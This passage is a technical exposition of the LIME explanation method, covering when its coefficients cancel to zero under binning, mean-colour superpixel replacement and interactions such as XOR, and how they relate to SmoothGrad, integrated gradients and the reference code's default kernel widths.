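If the training data are spread evenly over [−10, 10] and divided into five bins, the bin means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. An instance at 0.1 falls in the bin with mean 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. With four bins, it was 3.33 times the slope. The table shows how the result alternates for a slope of 1.

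| Number of bins | Coefficient for an instance at 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten columns of such data and an instance whose value in each column was near the centre. They ran LIME 100 times with four bins and 100 times with five, using 5,000 samples and the default bandwidth. With five bins, all ten coefficients fell to around zero, as the formula predicts. If every slope were 1, the sampling noise around those zeros would have a standard deviation of about 0.65, and LIME's bar chart would rank the ten features by noise alone. A user could hardly detect the problem from the surrogate's R², which is only about 0.07 for this instance even with four bins.

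When the data is skewed, a feature that matters can receive a coefficient near zero even with the default of four bins. In an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the values between the median and the upper quartile have exactly the same mean as the whole distribution. LIME's truncated Gaussian draws shift the bin means a little, so the coefficient in that bin isn't exactly zero. For a slope of 1 and a mean of 1, it is about −0.08, compared with −1.25 in the lowest bin and 2.13 in the highest. The bank's income coefficient of 0.003 in the earlier example has the same cause.

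Garreau and von Luxburg don't consider this a good property, because a user shouldn't be able to erase a meaningful feature by changing the discretisation. But arguably there is little to explain about a value near the average. The SHAP value of this instance is 0.1, which is much closer to the five-bin coefficient of 0 than to the four-bin coefficient of 3.33. For a positive slope, the coefficients rise from the lowest bin to the highest and sum to zero, so they must change sign somewhere. With an odd number of bins on symmetric data, this happens at the middle bin, whose coefficient is zero.

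The reply is weaker near the edges of that bin. An instance at 1.9 has a SHAP value of 1.9, but with five bins its coefficient is still 0. The user also can't learn from either comparison with the average that the model's output would change if the value did. Running LIME again with a different number of bins, preferably switching from odd to even, reveals the problem. Explaining a second instance from another bin also works, because a linear model's coefficients can't be zero in every bin unless the slope is zero.

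(Garreau and von Luxburg also write that the sign change violates demand monotonicity. This axiom requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution shouldn't fall either. Under the default weights, the limit coefficients do satisfy it. The average output in the instance's bin can only rise from one bin to the next, and the average it is compared with can only fall.)

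### Superpixels that LIME cannot hide

If a superpixel has a uniform colour, replacing it with its mean colour leaves the image unchanged. Its coefficient is then exactly zero for any model when the bandwidth is unlimited, and negligible at the default bandwidth. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that a superpixel may matter a great deal to the prediction and still get a coefficient near zero if it resembles its replacement.

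A superpixel with visible texture can vanish too. Take the four pixels from the earlier example, with values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but suppose the linear model gives them all the same coefficient, 2. With black as the replacement, LIME's coefficient is 2 × 3.0 = 6. With the mean, 0.75, it is

2 × (0.15 + 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.15) = 0,

because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. The same happens with any model, linear or not, that uses only the superpixel's average brightness. A model that recognises night photographs by their total brightness would get zeros for the entire image, since no combination of mean-coloured patches changes the total.

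Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, tested how much information mean colouring hides. The image classifier Inception v3 gave a photograph a probability of 83% for "Eskimo dog". They divided the photograph into 11 segments and hid all but one. Filling the hidden segments with their mean colours lowered the probability only to 77%, while filling them with black lowered it to 9%. Mean colouring left much of the information in place, partly because it preserves edges between differently coloured patches. It hides even less when segments are small, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

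They then ran LIME with each replacement on the same random draws. The two most important segments had coefficients of 0.41 and 0.33 with mean colours, but 0.30 and 0.33 with black, so their order reversed. Sokol and Flach also observe that patches of snow still look like snow after mean colouring, and question whether LIME showed that snow mattered in the wolf-and-husky example. But mean colouring should make it harder to detect that a model relies on snow, so it doesn't explain why LIME found that reliance.

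Under mean replacement, a zero correctly indicates that the pattern inside a patch doesn't matter, but it is misleading if the user wants to know whether the patch as a whole matters. To find that out, the user can rerun LIME with another replacement colour. For uniform patches, the user can detect the problem without querying the model, by checking how far each superpixel's pixels are from their mean.

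Using another replacement colour can also bias the explanation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image can make a convolutional network choose the wrong class, whichever part is masked. The network seems to respond to the mask instead of the remaining pixels, and LIME's explanations can then be indistinguishable from random ones. A coefficient that is large with black but zero with the mean colour might therefore be caused by the black mask. It is better evidence that the region matters if white and grey also give a large value.

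### A detector that stays silent

The replacement can also make every coefficient zero. For example, the shape detector returns 0 for an image in which 39 of the shape's 40 pixels are bright and one is dark. If LIME hides superpixels with black, it can only darken pixels, so the dark pixel stays dark and the model returns 0 for every sample. Garreau and Mardaoui's proposition for shape detectors then gives a coefficient of zero for every superpixel.

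The zeros correctly indicate that no visible part of this image raises or lowers the output, but they don't reveal that a single dark pixel made the detector fail. With white as the replacement, hiding that pixel's superpixel turns the detector on, so that superpixel gets a coefficient of −1 and all others get 0. The user can notice the problem before trying another colour, because the model's output is identical for all samples.

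### Exactly one part, or at least one

Interactions can cancel a coefficient even when the replacement hides everything it should. Suppose a shop's model flags photographs that show only one shoe of a pair. The left shoe fills one superpixel and the right shoe another, so the model's output is

z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂,

which is 1 when exactly one shoe is visible (the exclusive-or function, XOR) and 0 otherwise. In the photograph to be explained, both shoes are visible and the output is 0. Hiding either one raises it to 1.

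With unlimited bandwidth, the coefficient of the left shoe is the model's average output with that shoe visible minus its average output with it hidden. The model returns 1 when exactly one shoe is visible. Since the right shoe is visible half of the time, the average output is 0.5 whether the left shoe is visible or hidden. The left shoe's coefficient is therefore 0, and by the same reasoning so is the right shoe's. The surrogate predicts 0.5 for every image. The table includes two other models for comparison.

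| The model returns 1 if the image shows | Average with left shoe visible | Average with left shoe hidden | Coefficient of each shoe | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one shoe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| at least one shoe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| both shoes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

LIME gives the same coefficients for "at least one" and "both", although hiding one shoe changes the output only in the second case. The intercepts differ (0.25 and −0.25), but the bar chart omits them. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) explains the connection: both functions consist of separate effects of the two features plus an XOR term. Here,

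- at least one = z₁/2 + z₂/2 + ½ × (exactly one)
- both = z₁/2 + z₂/2 − ½ × (exactly one).

Explanations add up, and XOR contributes nothing to either coefficient, so both models keep only the two halves.

A linear surrogate can represent only the effect of each feature averaged over the states of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves more generally that, when features are independent, the additive summary of a model with the lowest squared error is the sum of the model's average single-feature effects. The share of the model's variance that this summary captures depends on the model and the data, not on the explanation method, so another additive method can't recover what LIME's linear fit leaves out.

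At the default bandwidth, LIME gives more weight to images with more parts visible, so the cancellation isn't perfect. Each shoe gets about −0.02 with 72 superpixels and about −0.15 with ten. For an XOR of two words in a long document, each word gets about −0.26. The negative signs are correct when both parts are present, since removing one raises the output.

Averaging can also hide a feature on which a tabular model directly depends. Raskutti and colleagues show this with the product x₁x₂, where the features are independent and average zero. Suppose LIME explains this model at (7, 7). The data has ten columns, each spread evenly over [−10, 10], and the model ignores eight of them. With unlimited bandwidth, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are both zero, because increasing either feature raises the output when the other is positive and lowers it equally when the other is negative. At the default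 bandwidth, both are about 1.3. If x₂ stayed in the instance's own bin, the coefficient of x₁ would be 75.

Redundancy shrinks coefficients but doesn't make them zero. Suppose k superpixels each show a dog, and a model returns 1 when at least one of them is visible. Each superpixel then matters only when the other k − 1 are hidden, and its coefficient with unlimited bandwidth is 1/2^(k−1), or 0.008 for eight dogs. Sokol and Flach give an example of redundancy in a real network, using a photograph whose hidden segments were filled with mean colours. With only the most important segment visible, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%. Revealing the second most important segment raised it only to 81%, although that segment's LIME coefficient was 0.33. The coefficient is much larger than this increase of 0.04 because it also averages over images in which the first segment is hidden.

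### Looking for interactions

Hiding one superpixel at a time exposes XOR, since the output jumps from 0 to 1, but it misses redundancy. A test of pairs finds both. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) compares the model's output at four points: with both features present, with only one, with only the other, and with neither. If the features don't interact, then

f(both) − f(only 1) − f(only 2) + f(neither) = 0.

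For the three shoe models, the left-hand side is −2 for "exactly one", −1 for "at least one" and 1 for "both", so it also distinguishes the two models that have the same LIME coefficients. The 72 superpixels form 2,556 pairs. Testing them all, with the rest of the image visible, takes 2,629 queries, compared with LIME's default of 1,000 samples. A user who suspects only a few pairs can test just those.

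Alternatively, one can add the products z_jz_k to LIME's regression. The fit is then exact for XOR, with coefficients 1, 1 and −2. The two coefficients that were zero become 1 because they now measure the effect of showing one shoe while the other is hidden. *Purifying Interaction Effects* notes that such models can be written in several ways that look contradictory but give identical outputs, so the single-feature coefficients mean little without the interaction terms.

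*Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports the same benefit for a neural network that computes XOR. Integrated Gradients, which assigns credit by averaging gradients, gave the same attributions when both features were on as when both were off. Adding pairwise terms distinguished the two inputs.

Pairwise terms can also fail. If a model returns 1 when an odd number of three superpixels is visible, fixing any two of them leaves an average output of one half, so a regression with all the pairwise products would detect no effect. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree replaces the linear surrogate with a regression tree, which can represent interactions among any number of features. But the usual tree-growing algorithm picks each split by its immediate improvement. For XOR, splitting first on a relevant superpixel brings no immediate improvement, so the tree may begin with an irrelevant one and need more depth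 to find the right pair.

### Is a zero an error?

One criticism of zero scores was made about Shapley values but also applies to LIME. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature relevant to a prediction has a Shapley value of exactly 0, while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. In this literature, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that the scores measure a different kind of importance. It argues that if a crucial feature gets 0 and a useless one gets the largest score, the scores will mislead people however they are interpreted.

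The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead defends the zero attribution, using a linear model of pixel values. A black pixel has the value 0, so it contributes 0 to the output whatever its coefficient. An attribution of 0 correctly describes that contribution and doesn't mean that the pixel is unimportant. By this argument, LIME was right to give zero to the black corner of the MNIST digit, even though the linear model had its largest coefficients there.

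Sarpong and Commey (2026), who survey many methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the reference value and the perturbations. They want studies to report those choices with the scores. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), Sokol and Flach likewise write that the interpretable features define the question an explanation answers. Raskutti and colleagues agree that cancellation through averaging isn't necessarily a defect, but they ask which kind of irrelevance a zero is meant to establish.

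By this standard, every zero LIME gives is correct. It means that the model's average output is the same in this bin as in the others, that painting the patch with its mean colour changes nothing, or that showing the left shoe raises the output as often as it lowers it. But a bar chart leaves out these explanations. It shows the range of the instance's bin, but not the average output in the other bins or the replacement colour. The defence is also weaker for XOR than for the other cases. An average income or a plain patch is at least unremarkable compared with its reference, whereas in the XOR example each shoe changes the output in every sample, and the zero is an average of +1 and −1.

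The distinction matters most when someone uses a zero as evidence that a model ignores a feature. Raskutti and colleagues describe fairness criteria as different ways of requiring that a protected attribute be irrelevant. Suppose an auditor is checking whether the bank's model uses age, and LIME gives age a coefficient of zero for one applicant. That applicant may be in an age bin with an average score. Running LIME on applicants from every age bin would reveal this, but it could still miss a model that favours older applicants in one region and younger ones in another. To detect that, the auditor has to change individual applicants' ages and query the model directly.

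## When do LIME's coefficients follow the gradient?

One can measure directly how an applicant's age affects the score by changing the age slightly and querying the model again. The change in score divided by the change in age approximates a partial derivative. The gradient ∇f(ξ) lists the partial derivatives at the instance ξ, one for each input. Users who read LIME's coefficients as local marginal effects are treating them as a gradient. Many go further and read the explanations as evidence about the data itself. Wang and colleagues found this in about 42.5% of the 181 studies they reviewed that used SHAP or LIME.

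The gradient at a single point can be erratic, so two other explanation methods average it. SmoothGrad averages over random noise around the instance:

SmoothGrad(ξ) = E[∇f(a)],

where a follows a normal distribution with mean ξ and standard deviation σ in every input. Integrated gradients averages along a straight path from a baseline ξ̄, such as a black image, and multiplies the result by the displacement from that baseline:

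IG_u = (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_u(ξ̄ + t(ξ − ξ̄)) dt.

SmoothGrad computes a slope, for example in score per thousand of income. Integrated gradients computes values in the units of the output, and these add up to f(ξ) − f(ξ̄) over all inputs. LIME is related to both methods, and which one it resembles more depends on the version of LIME.

### Without bins: SmoothGrad

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse a variant they call C-LIME, for continuous LIME. It has no bins, distance weights or penalty. It draws normally distributed samples a centred on the instance and fits a linear regression to their original values. With Σ now standing for the covariance matrix of these samples, their theorem says that the coefficients converge to

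Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)],

which is SmoothGrad.

With one feature, the proof takes a few lines. The slope of a regression is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, here σ². The normal density φ with mean ξ satisfies φ′(a) = −(a − ξ)φ(a)/σ². Therefore

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − ξ) f(a) φ(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) φ′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) φ(a) da,

where the last step is integration by parts. Dividing by σ² leaves E[f′(a)]. This identity is known as Stein's lemma.

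For f(x) = x², the derivative at a is 2a, which averages 2ξ. C-LIME's limit is then the exact gradient, however wide the noise, so it is −12 at ξ = −6 and 12 at ξ = 6. In the earlier example with four bins, tabular LIME gave both instances +33.3. For f(x) = x³, C-LIME's limit is 3ξ² + 3σ², which depends on the width of the noise. At ξ = 0 with σ = 1, the limit is 3, although the gradient is 0.

LIME's coefficients follow the gradient at the instance only if the samples are centred on the instance. If LIME draws them around the mean of the data and weights them by raw distance, the weighted samples are still normally distributed, but around the shifted mean μ̃ from the analysis of the bandwidth. LIME without bins then returns the average gradient around μ̃. For example, with standard normal data, ν = 2.74 and an instance at 3, the shifted mean is 0.35. The coefficient for x² is then 0.7, while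 the gradient at the instance is 6.

A ridge penalty does less harm because, with equal noise in every feature, it multiplies all of C-LIME's coefficients by the same factor, σ²/(σ² + λ), which preserves their signs and order. Here λ is the penalty relative to the average squared error, so the code's penalty of 1 with 5,000 samples corresponds to λ = 0.0002. This penalty barely changes the coefficients at σ = 1 but shrinks them by two thirds at σ = 0.01.

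### Stability and sample size

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that these explanations change gradually as the instance moves, but the constant in their bound is too small. They state that if the gradient is never longer than G, moving the instance by a distance h changes the limit explanation by at most Gh/(2σ). For f(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the explanation rises at a rate of about 0.80/σ at zero, which exceeds the 0.50/σ that the bound allows. The proof omits a factor of 2 when it converts the difference between two densities into a total variation distance. Restoring it gives a bound of Gh/σ, so the explanations still change gradually.

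Binned LIME has no such guarantee, because its coefficients can jump at the edge of a bin. For the bank's linear model, C-LIME gives income a coefficient of 0.004 everywhere.

For a finite number of samples, Agarwal and colleagues give two bounds. SmoothGrad is within ε of its limit with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ),

where C is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME, with model outputs between −1 and 1, the condition is

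n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖ξ‖, ‖ξ‖, 1/σ²)².

This grows only slightly faster than the number of features d, compared with d⁷p⁸ for tabular LIME with bins. The bound also depends on ‖ξ‖, the instance's distance from the origin, and becomes infinite for an instance at the origin. This dependence is an artifact of the theorem's proof, which leaves out the intercept. Moving the origin doesn't change the slopes of a regression with an intercept.

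The experiments used small neural networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features, trained on simulated data, online shopping sessions and Polish company bankruptcies. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations with about 100 samples or more. SmoothGrad needed fewer samples to become stable, which makes sense because it uses the gradients directly, while C-LIME estimates them from the network's outputs.

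Both methods also converged faster with narrower noise, although the bound for C-LIME grows without limit as σ shrinks. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains the mismatch. The smoothness of their networks supports this. Over a neighbourhood of width σ, a smooth function departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to σ². As σ shrinks, the regression's errors therefore shrink faster than the spread of its inputs, and the slope becomes more precise.

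A later result suggests that LIME and SmoothGrad are interchangeable in at least one application. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) looks for the lowest-cost change to a person's data that would reverse an unfavourable decision and still do so after the model changes. The search needs a linear approximation of the model, and using SmoothGrad instead of LIME to obtain it had little effect on the cost of the recommended changes. This evidence is indirect, because two different approximations can lead to changes of similar cost.

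### Jumps and curvature

Integration by parts fails if the function jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires only that the derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite average. A step function meets both conditions, but the theorem fails for it. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while the regression slope is the height of the step times the normal density at that point.

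Suppose a model's score jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at an income of 45 thousand and is constant elsewhere. For an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and noise of σ = 10 thousand, C-LIME gives a slope of 0.014 per thousand, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both give 0. Both also give 0 for every decision tree and random forest, because their outputs are constant between splits. The zero is correct as a derivative but useless to this applicant, whose score would fall by 0.4 if their income dropped by slightly more than 5 thousand. C-LIME's slope also stays stable near the jump, because the noise density there changes smoothly as the instance moves.

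In the census experiment, Patel ran LIME without bins on a forest that received rounded ages, so the forest's output was constant in age within each rounding interval. When rounding changed the forest's prediction, SHAP's value for age tended to change with it, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10. One of Patel's explanations is that LIME's coefficient is a slope, so the intercept can absorb a shift in the overall level of the output. Another is noise, since LIME's coefficients varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's values across repeated runs. Patel notes that the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

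A separate problem is that curvature makes a linear surrogate inaccurate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives an informal proposition that the surrogate's error within a small radius r of the instance is at least cr²‖H‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and c is a positive constant. This error stays above zero however small r is, as the paper stresses, but the model's output typically changes in proportion to r. The error therefore becomes negligible compared with the change in output as r shrinks, unless the gradient is close to zero.

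The slope can also be correct when the fit is poor. For x² at ξ = 1 with σ = 1, C-LIME's R² is 0.67, but its slope equals the gradient exactly. The samples lie symmetrically around the instance, so the effects of curvature on the two sides cancel. The distortion for x³ comes from the third derivative.

### With bins: a different factor for each feature

*Explaining the Explainer* shows that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to its partial derivatives, even with bins, but each feature has its own factor of proportionality. In the paper's example, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1, so the factors are 1.14 and 0.41. If the second slope were −20, its coefficient would be −8.2, and LIME would still rank the first feature higher even though the model is twice as sensitive to the second.

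The factor can be negative with raw-distance weights and a narrow bandwidth, and also with the default weights. Under the default weights, it is the mean of the instance's bin minus the average of the other bins' means. For evenly spread data and four bins, this difference is negative in the two lower bins, so a column's coefficient has the opposite sign to its slope for half of all instances.

A user who knows that the model is linear can compute this factor and divide the coefficient by it to recover the slope. For the bank's lowest income bin, the coefficient is −0.179 and the factor is −44.7, so the slope is 0.004. In the third bin, the factor is only 0.67, and dividing by it would magnify the sampling noise. For a nonlinear model, the correction can get both the sign and the size of the gradient wrong. With f(x) = x² and evenly spread data, the gradient at 2.5 is 5, but the corrected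 coefficient is −10.

*Explaining the Explainer* also tests a nonlinear model, a kernel ridge regression trained on the 13 features of the Boston housing data. The paper estimates the model's partial derivatives at one instance, puts them into the formula for linear models and compares the results with 20 runs of LIME at ν = 1, each with 1,000 samples. It reports that the two "seem to roughly agree" but gives no numerical measure. The regression used a wide kernel, with a scale parameter of 5. If the features were standardised, the model was probably close to linear over much of the region that received weight, so this was an easy case. The agreement also supports a formula that multiplies the derivatives by unequal factors, so it is no reason to read the coefficients themselves as derivatives.

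### On images: integrated gradients

For a model that is linear in the pixels, image LIME's coefficient for superpixel j is the sum of λ_u(ξ_u − ξ̄_u) over its pixels, where ξ̄ is the replacement image. Garreau and Mardaoui extend this to other models by approximating f with a linear function between ξ̄ and ξ. For the coefficient of each pixel they take g_u, the average of the partial derivative along the straight path between the two images. Putting g_u in place of λ_u gives

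β_j ≈ Σ_{u in J_j} (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) g_u.

Each term is the integrated gradient of one pixel with the replacement image as the baseline, so LIME's coefficient should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients over the superpixel.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path instead of taking it only at ξ, because the gradient can saturate. When a network is very confident, its output is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero even for the parts of the image that made it confident.

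The relation is exact not only for linear models but for any model that is a sum of smooth functions that each depend on one superpixel. In such a model, the integrated gradients within a superpixel add up to the value of that superpixel's function on the original pixels minus its value on the replacement, which is also LIME's coefficient. Any disagreement in the limit must therefore come from interactions between superpixels.

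The next table shows the effect of interactions. The variable s_j falls from 1 to 0 as superpixel j fades from its original pixels to the replacement. LIME's bandwidth is unlimited. The second column gives the gradient at the instance times the displacement, summed over the pixels in superpixel 1.

| Model's output | Gradient × displacement | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ + s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
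| 1/(1 + e^(10 − 20s₁)), which saturates | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s₁s₂ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| s₁s₂s₃ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂ (exactly one) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, LIME and integrated gradients both miss a feature that the plain gradient detects. In general, the two methods evaluate the network on different images. Integrated gradients fades all the superpixels together, while LIME either keeps each one intact or replaces it fully. The only images they share are the original and the complete replacement, so they need not agree on a network with strong interactions.

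Garreau and Mardaoui measured the agreement on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, ten categories) and the 2017 ImageNet challenge. For each image, they listed the superpixels with the largest positive values under each method, then divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Network | Images | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
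| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The ImageNet photographs have 60 superpixels on average, so two random lists of five would score about 0.05. (The paper gives 0.06 for lists of ten, but the correct figure is about 0.09.) A score of 0.35 means that the methods share between two and three of their top five superpixels. On InceptionV3, the methods therefore agree far more than they would by chance, but not enough for one to replace the other. Their coefficients also differed considerably, even where the lists overlapped.

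Where the link between LIME and integrated gradients holds, integrated gradients takes much less computation, with 20 gradient evaluations per image against LIME's 1,000 queries. But it needs access to the network's gradients, which a user with a black box doesn't have. It also fails for a random forest, because all the integrated gradients are zero.

The three ImageNet networks date from 2016 to 2018. Later comparisons used other kinds of data and disagree with each other. On tabular data, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju found in 2022 that LIME's explanations were close to those of integrated gradients. But on text, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that LIME agreed most with a version of SHAP, and that every pair of methods that included integrated gradients or gradient times input was in the group with the least agreement.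 One possible reason is the baseline, since LIME deletes or replaces whole words, while integrated gradients passes through blends of word vectors that don't correspond to any text.

For the one-layer attention classifier, LIME and gradient times input share only their leading term, as shown earlier. In Lopardo and colleagues' example film review, only these two of the methods compared marked any word as lowering the score.

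### One framework for both families

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as versions of one procedure, which they call local function approximation. Each method picks the linear model that best matches f over a set of perturbed inputs. The methods differ in how they perturb the input and in whether they match f's outputs or its gradients.

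| Method | Perturbed inputs | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | instance plus normal noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | instance plus normal noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to zero | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | whole instance multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times input | the same, with numbers close to 1 | gradients |
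| LIME | random features set to zero, exponential weights | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | outputs |

The version of LIME in this table sets features to zero and does not bin them. Han and colleagues exclude surrogates with 0/1 inputs when the model's inputs are continuous, because the surrogate and the model then have different domains. Their framework therefore does not cover default tabular LIME.

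Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by testing whether each one recovers the coefficients of a linear black box. On continuous data, the three methods that add noise pass, while the other five return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the plain gradient for continuous data. But this test favours methods that return slopes. A loan applicant who asks how much income contributed to the score wants the coefficient multiplied by their income, and dividing that product by the income recovers the coefficient unless the income is zero.

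Their second argument against 0/1 perturbations is stronger. Take f(x) = sin(x) and an instance at π. The output is 0 both at the instance and with the feature set to zero, so LIME reports a coefficient of 0, although the slope at the instance is −1. Rescaling cannot fix this, because the method queries f only at 0 and π and gets no information about what happens between them.

In Han and colleagues' experiments on life expectancy and home loans, the methods fell into two groups when explaining a neural network, as the theory predicts. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed the other group. Han and colleagues then disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. The output changed least for LIME's group when they set those features to zero, and for SmoothGrad's group when they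 added normal noise, so which group looks more faithful depends on the test.

They also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because one can always choose a neighbourhood that contains the point where the explanation fits worst. Anyone giving an explanation therefore has to state which neighbourhood it covers. Sarpong and Commey similarly treat locality as a modelling assumption about which perturbations should represent realistic alternatives, not just as a matter of distance.

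Tan and colleagues' framework also covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the gradient, but they use it to argue for sampling closer to the instance. They find that LIME's perturbed ImageNet pictures lie at a distance of about 0.7‖ξ‖ from the original. Replacing the hidden parts with black would be enough to produce this distance, since hiding half of an image removes about half of its squared length, and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Their alternative, GLIME-Gauss, adds normal noise to the instance and, apart from the penalty, converges to SmoothGrad. They show that sampling close to the instance improves accuracy there, as we would expect from Han and colleagues' results.

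People also preferred GLIME's explanations to LIME's in two tests with ten participants each. When the model was right, the average rating out of 5 was 3.37 for GLIME and 2.96 for LIME. When the model was wrong, it was 3.42 for GLIME and 2.33 for LIME. These ratings measure how convincing or helpful people found the explanations, not how accurately the explanations describe the model.

Even an exact gradient tells us little about how the model behaves a short distance away. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation gives no tangible information about a complex model unless we also assume that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the average of f over the noise. If we assume a limit on how steep f can be, the stability result for SmoothGrad bounds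 how much the smoothed model's output changes nearby. Suppose the bank's score never changes by more than 0.01 per thousand of income, the noise has σ = 10, and an applicant's smoothed slope is 0.004. With the result's sharp constant of 0.80, a rise in income of 5 thousand increases the smoothed score by between 0.01 and 0.03. The limit of 0.01 per thousand has to come from knowledge of the model, because no finite number of queries can rule out a steeper section between the queried points.

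## How much depends on the defaults of the reference code?

Most users run the public Python package, marcotcr/lime, with its default settings. The theorems follow that package closely but not exactly.

| Setting | Default in the code | In the theorems | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular kernel width | 0.75√d | any ν, with √(0.75d) or 0.75d given as the default | none for additive models, usually small for others |
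| Text kernel width | 25, on cosine distance times 100 | 0.25, on cosine distance | none |
| Image kernel width | 0.25, on cosine distance | the same | none |
| Probability of each bin | its frequency in the training data | equal | none unless the column has many tied values |
| First sample | the instance itself | a random draw | none in the limit |
| Ridge penalty | 1 | 0 | negligible at the default widths |
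| Features in the final fit | up to 10 for tabular data and text, all for images | all | none for tabular limits, a shift for text |
| Deleted words | removed | removed for TF-IDF models, replaced by a placeholder for attention | the attention formula needs a non-default option |
| Superpixels | quickshift algorithm with a random seed | fixed in advance | each result holds for one segmentation |

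### The kernel width

The LIME package's default width for tabular data is 0.75√d. Garreau and von Luxburg use √(0.75d), which is slightly larger, and *Explaining the Explainer* gives 0.75d. The table compares the three widths for ten columns and four bins.

| Width | Value | Weight of a sample that differs in every column | Share of the total weight on samples that match in a given column |
|---|---|---|---|
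| 0.75√d (code) | 2.37 | 0.41 | 26.7% |
| √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 | 26.3% |
| 0.75d | 7.50 | 0.91 | 25.2% |

The width affects the limit explanation only through the share in the last column, which is 25% without any weighting. Results computed for a width of √(0.75d) therefore apply to the code almost unchanged. The differences are larger when the data has only two columns. In the earlier example where the effect of income depended on the age bin, the income coefficient is 0.001 at the code's width and −0.002 at √(0.75d). The sign changes, but both values are practically zero.

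The kernel formula can also cause confusion, because the code takes the square root of exp(−D²/width²) and the formula in the 2016 paper has no square root. The square root equals exp(−D²/(2 × width²)), so the code's width is the ν of the theory. With a width of 0.75√d, a sample that differs in every column gets a weight of 0.41 in the code but 0.17 under the paper's formula.

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its width of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. The image code does not rescale the distance, so a user who copied its width of 0.25 into the text explainer would make the kernel 100 times too narrow. In a document with 50 distinct words, a sample with one word missing would have a weight of 0.0003, and the ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients to less than a thousandth of their size.

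Setting the width too large does little harm. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, part of a Python library that wraps LIME, uses a width of 25 for tabular data, whatever the number of columns. The default width in the reference code reaches 25 only at about 1,100 columns. With a width of 25 and ten columns, every sample has a weight above 0.99, so the unlimited-bandwidth formulas describe the result almost exactly.

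### What the code draws

The code always uses the instance itself as the first sample. For text, LIME therefore queries the intact document once, even though its random draws always delete at least one word. One sample in 5,000 has no influence on the limit, but it can outweigh all the others combined when the kernel is narrow. With ten columns and ν = 0.5, the instance has a weight of 1, while the other 4,999 samples have a total weight of about 0.14 on average.

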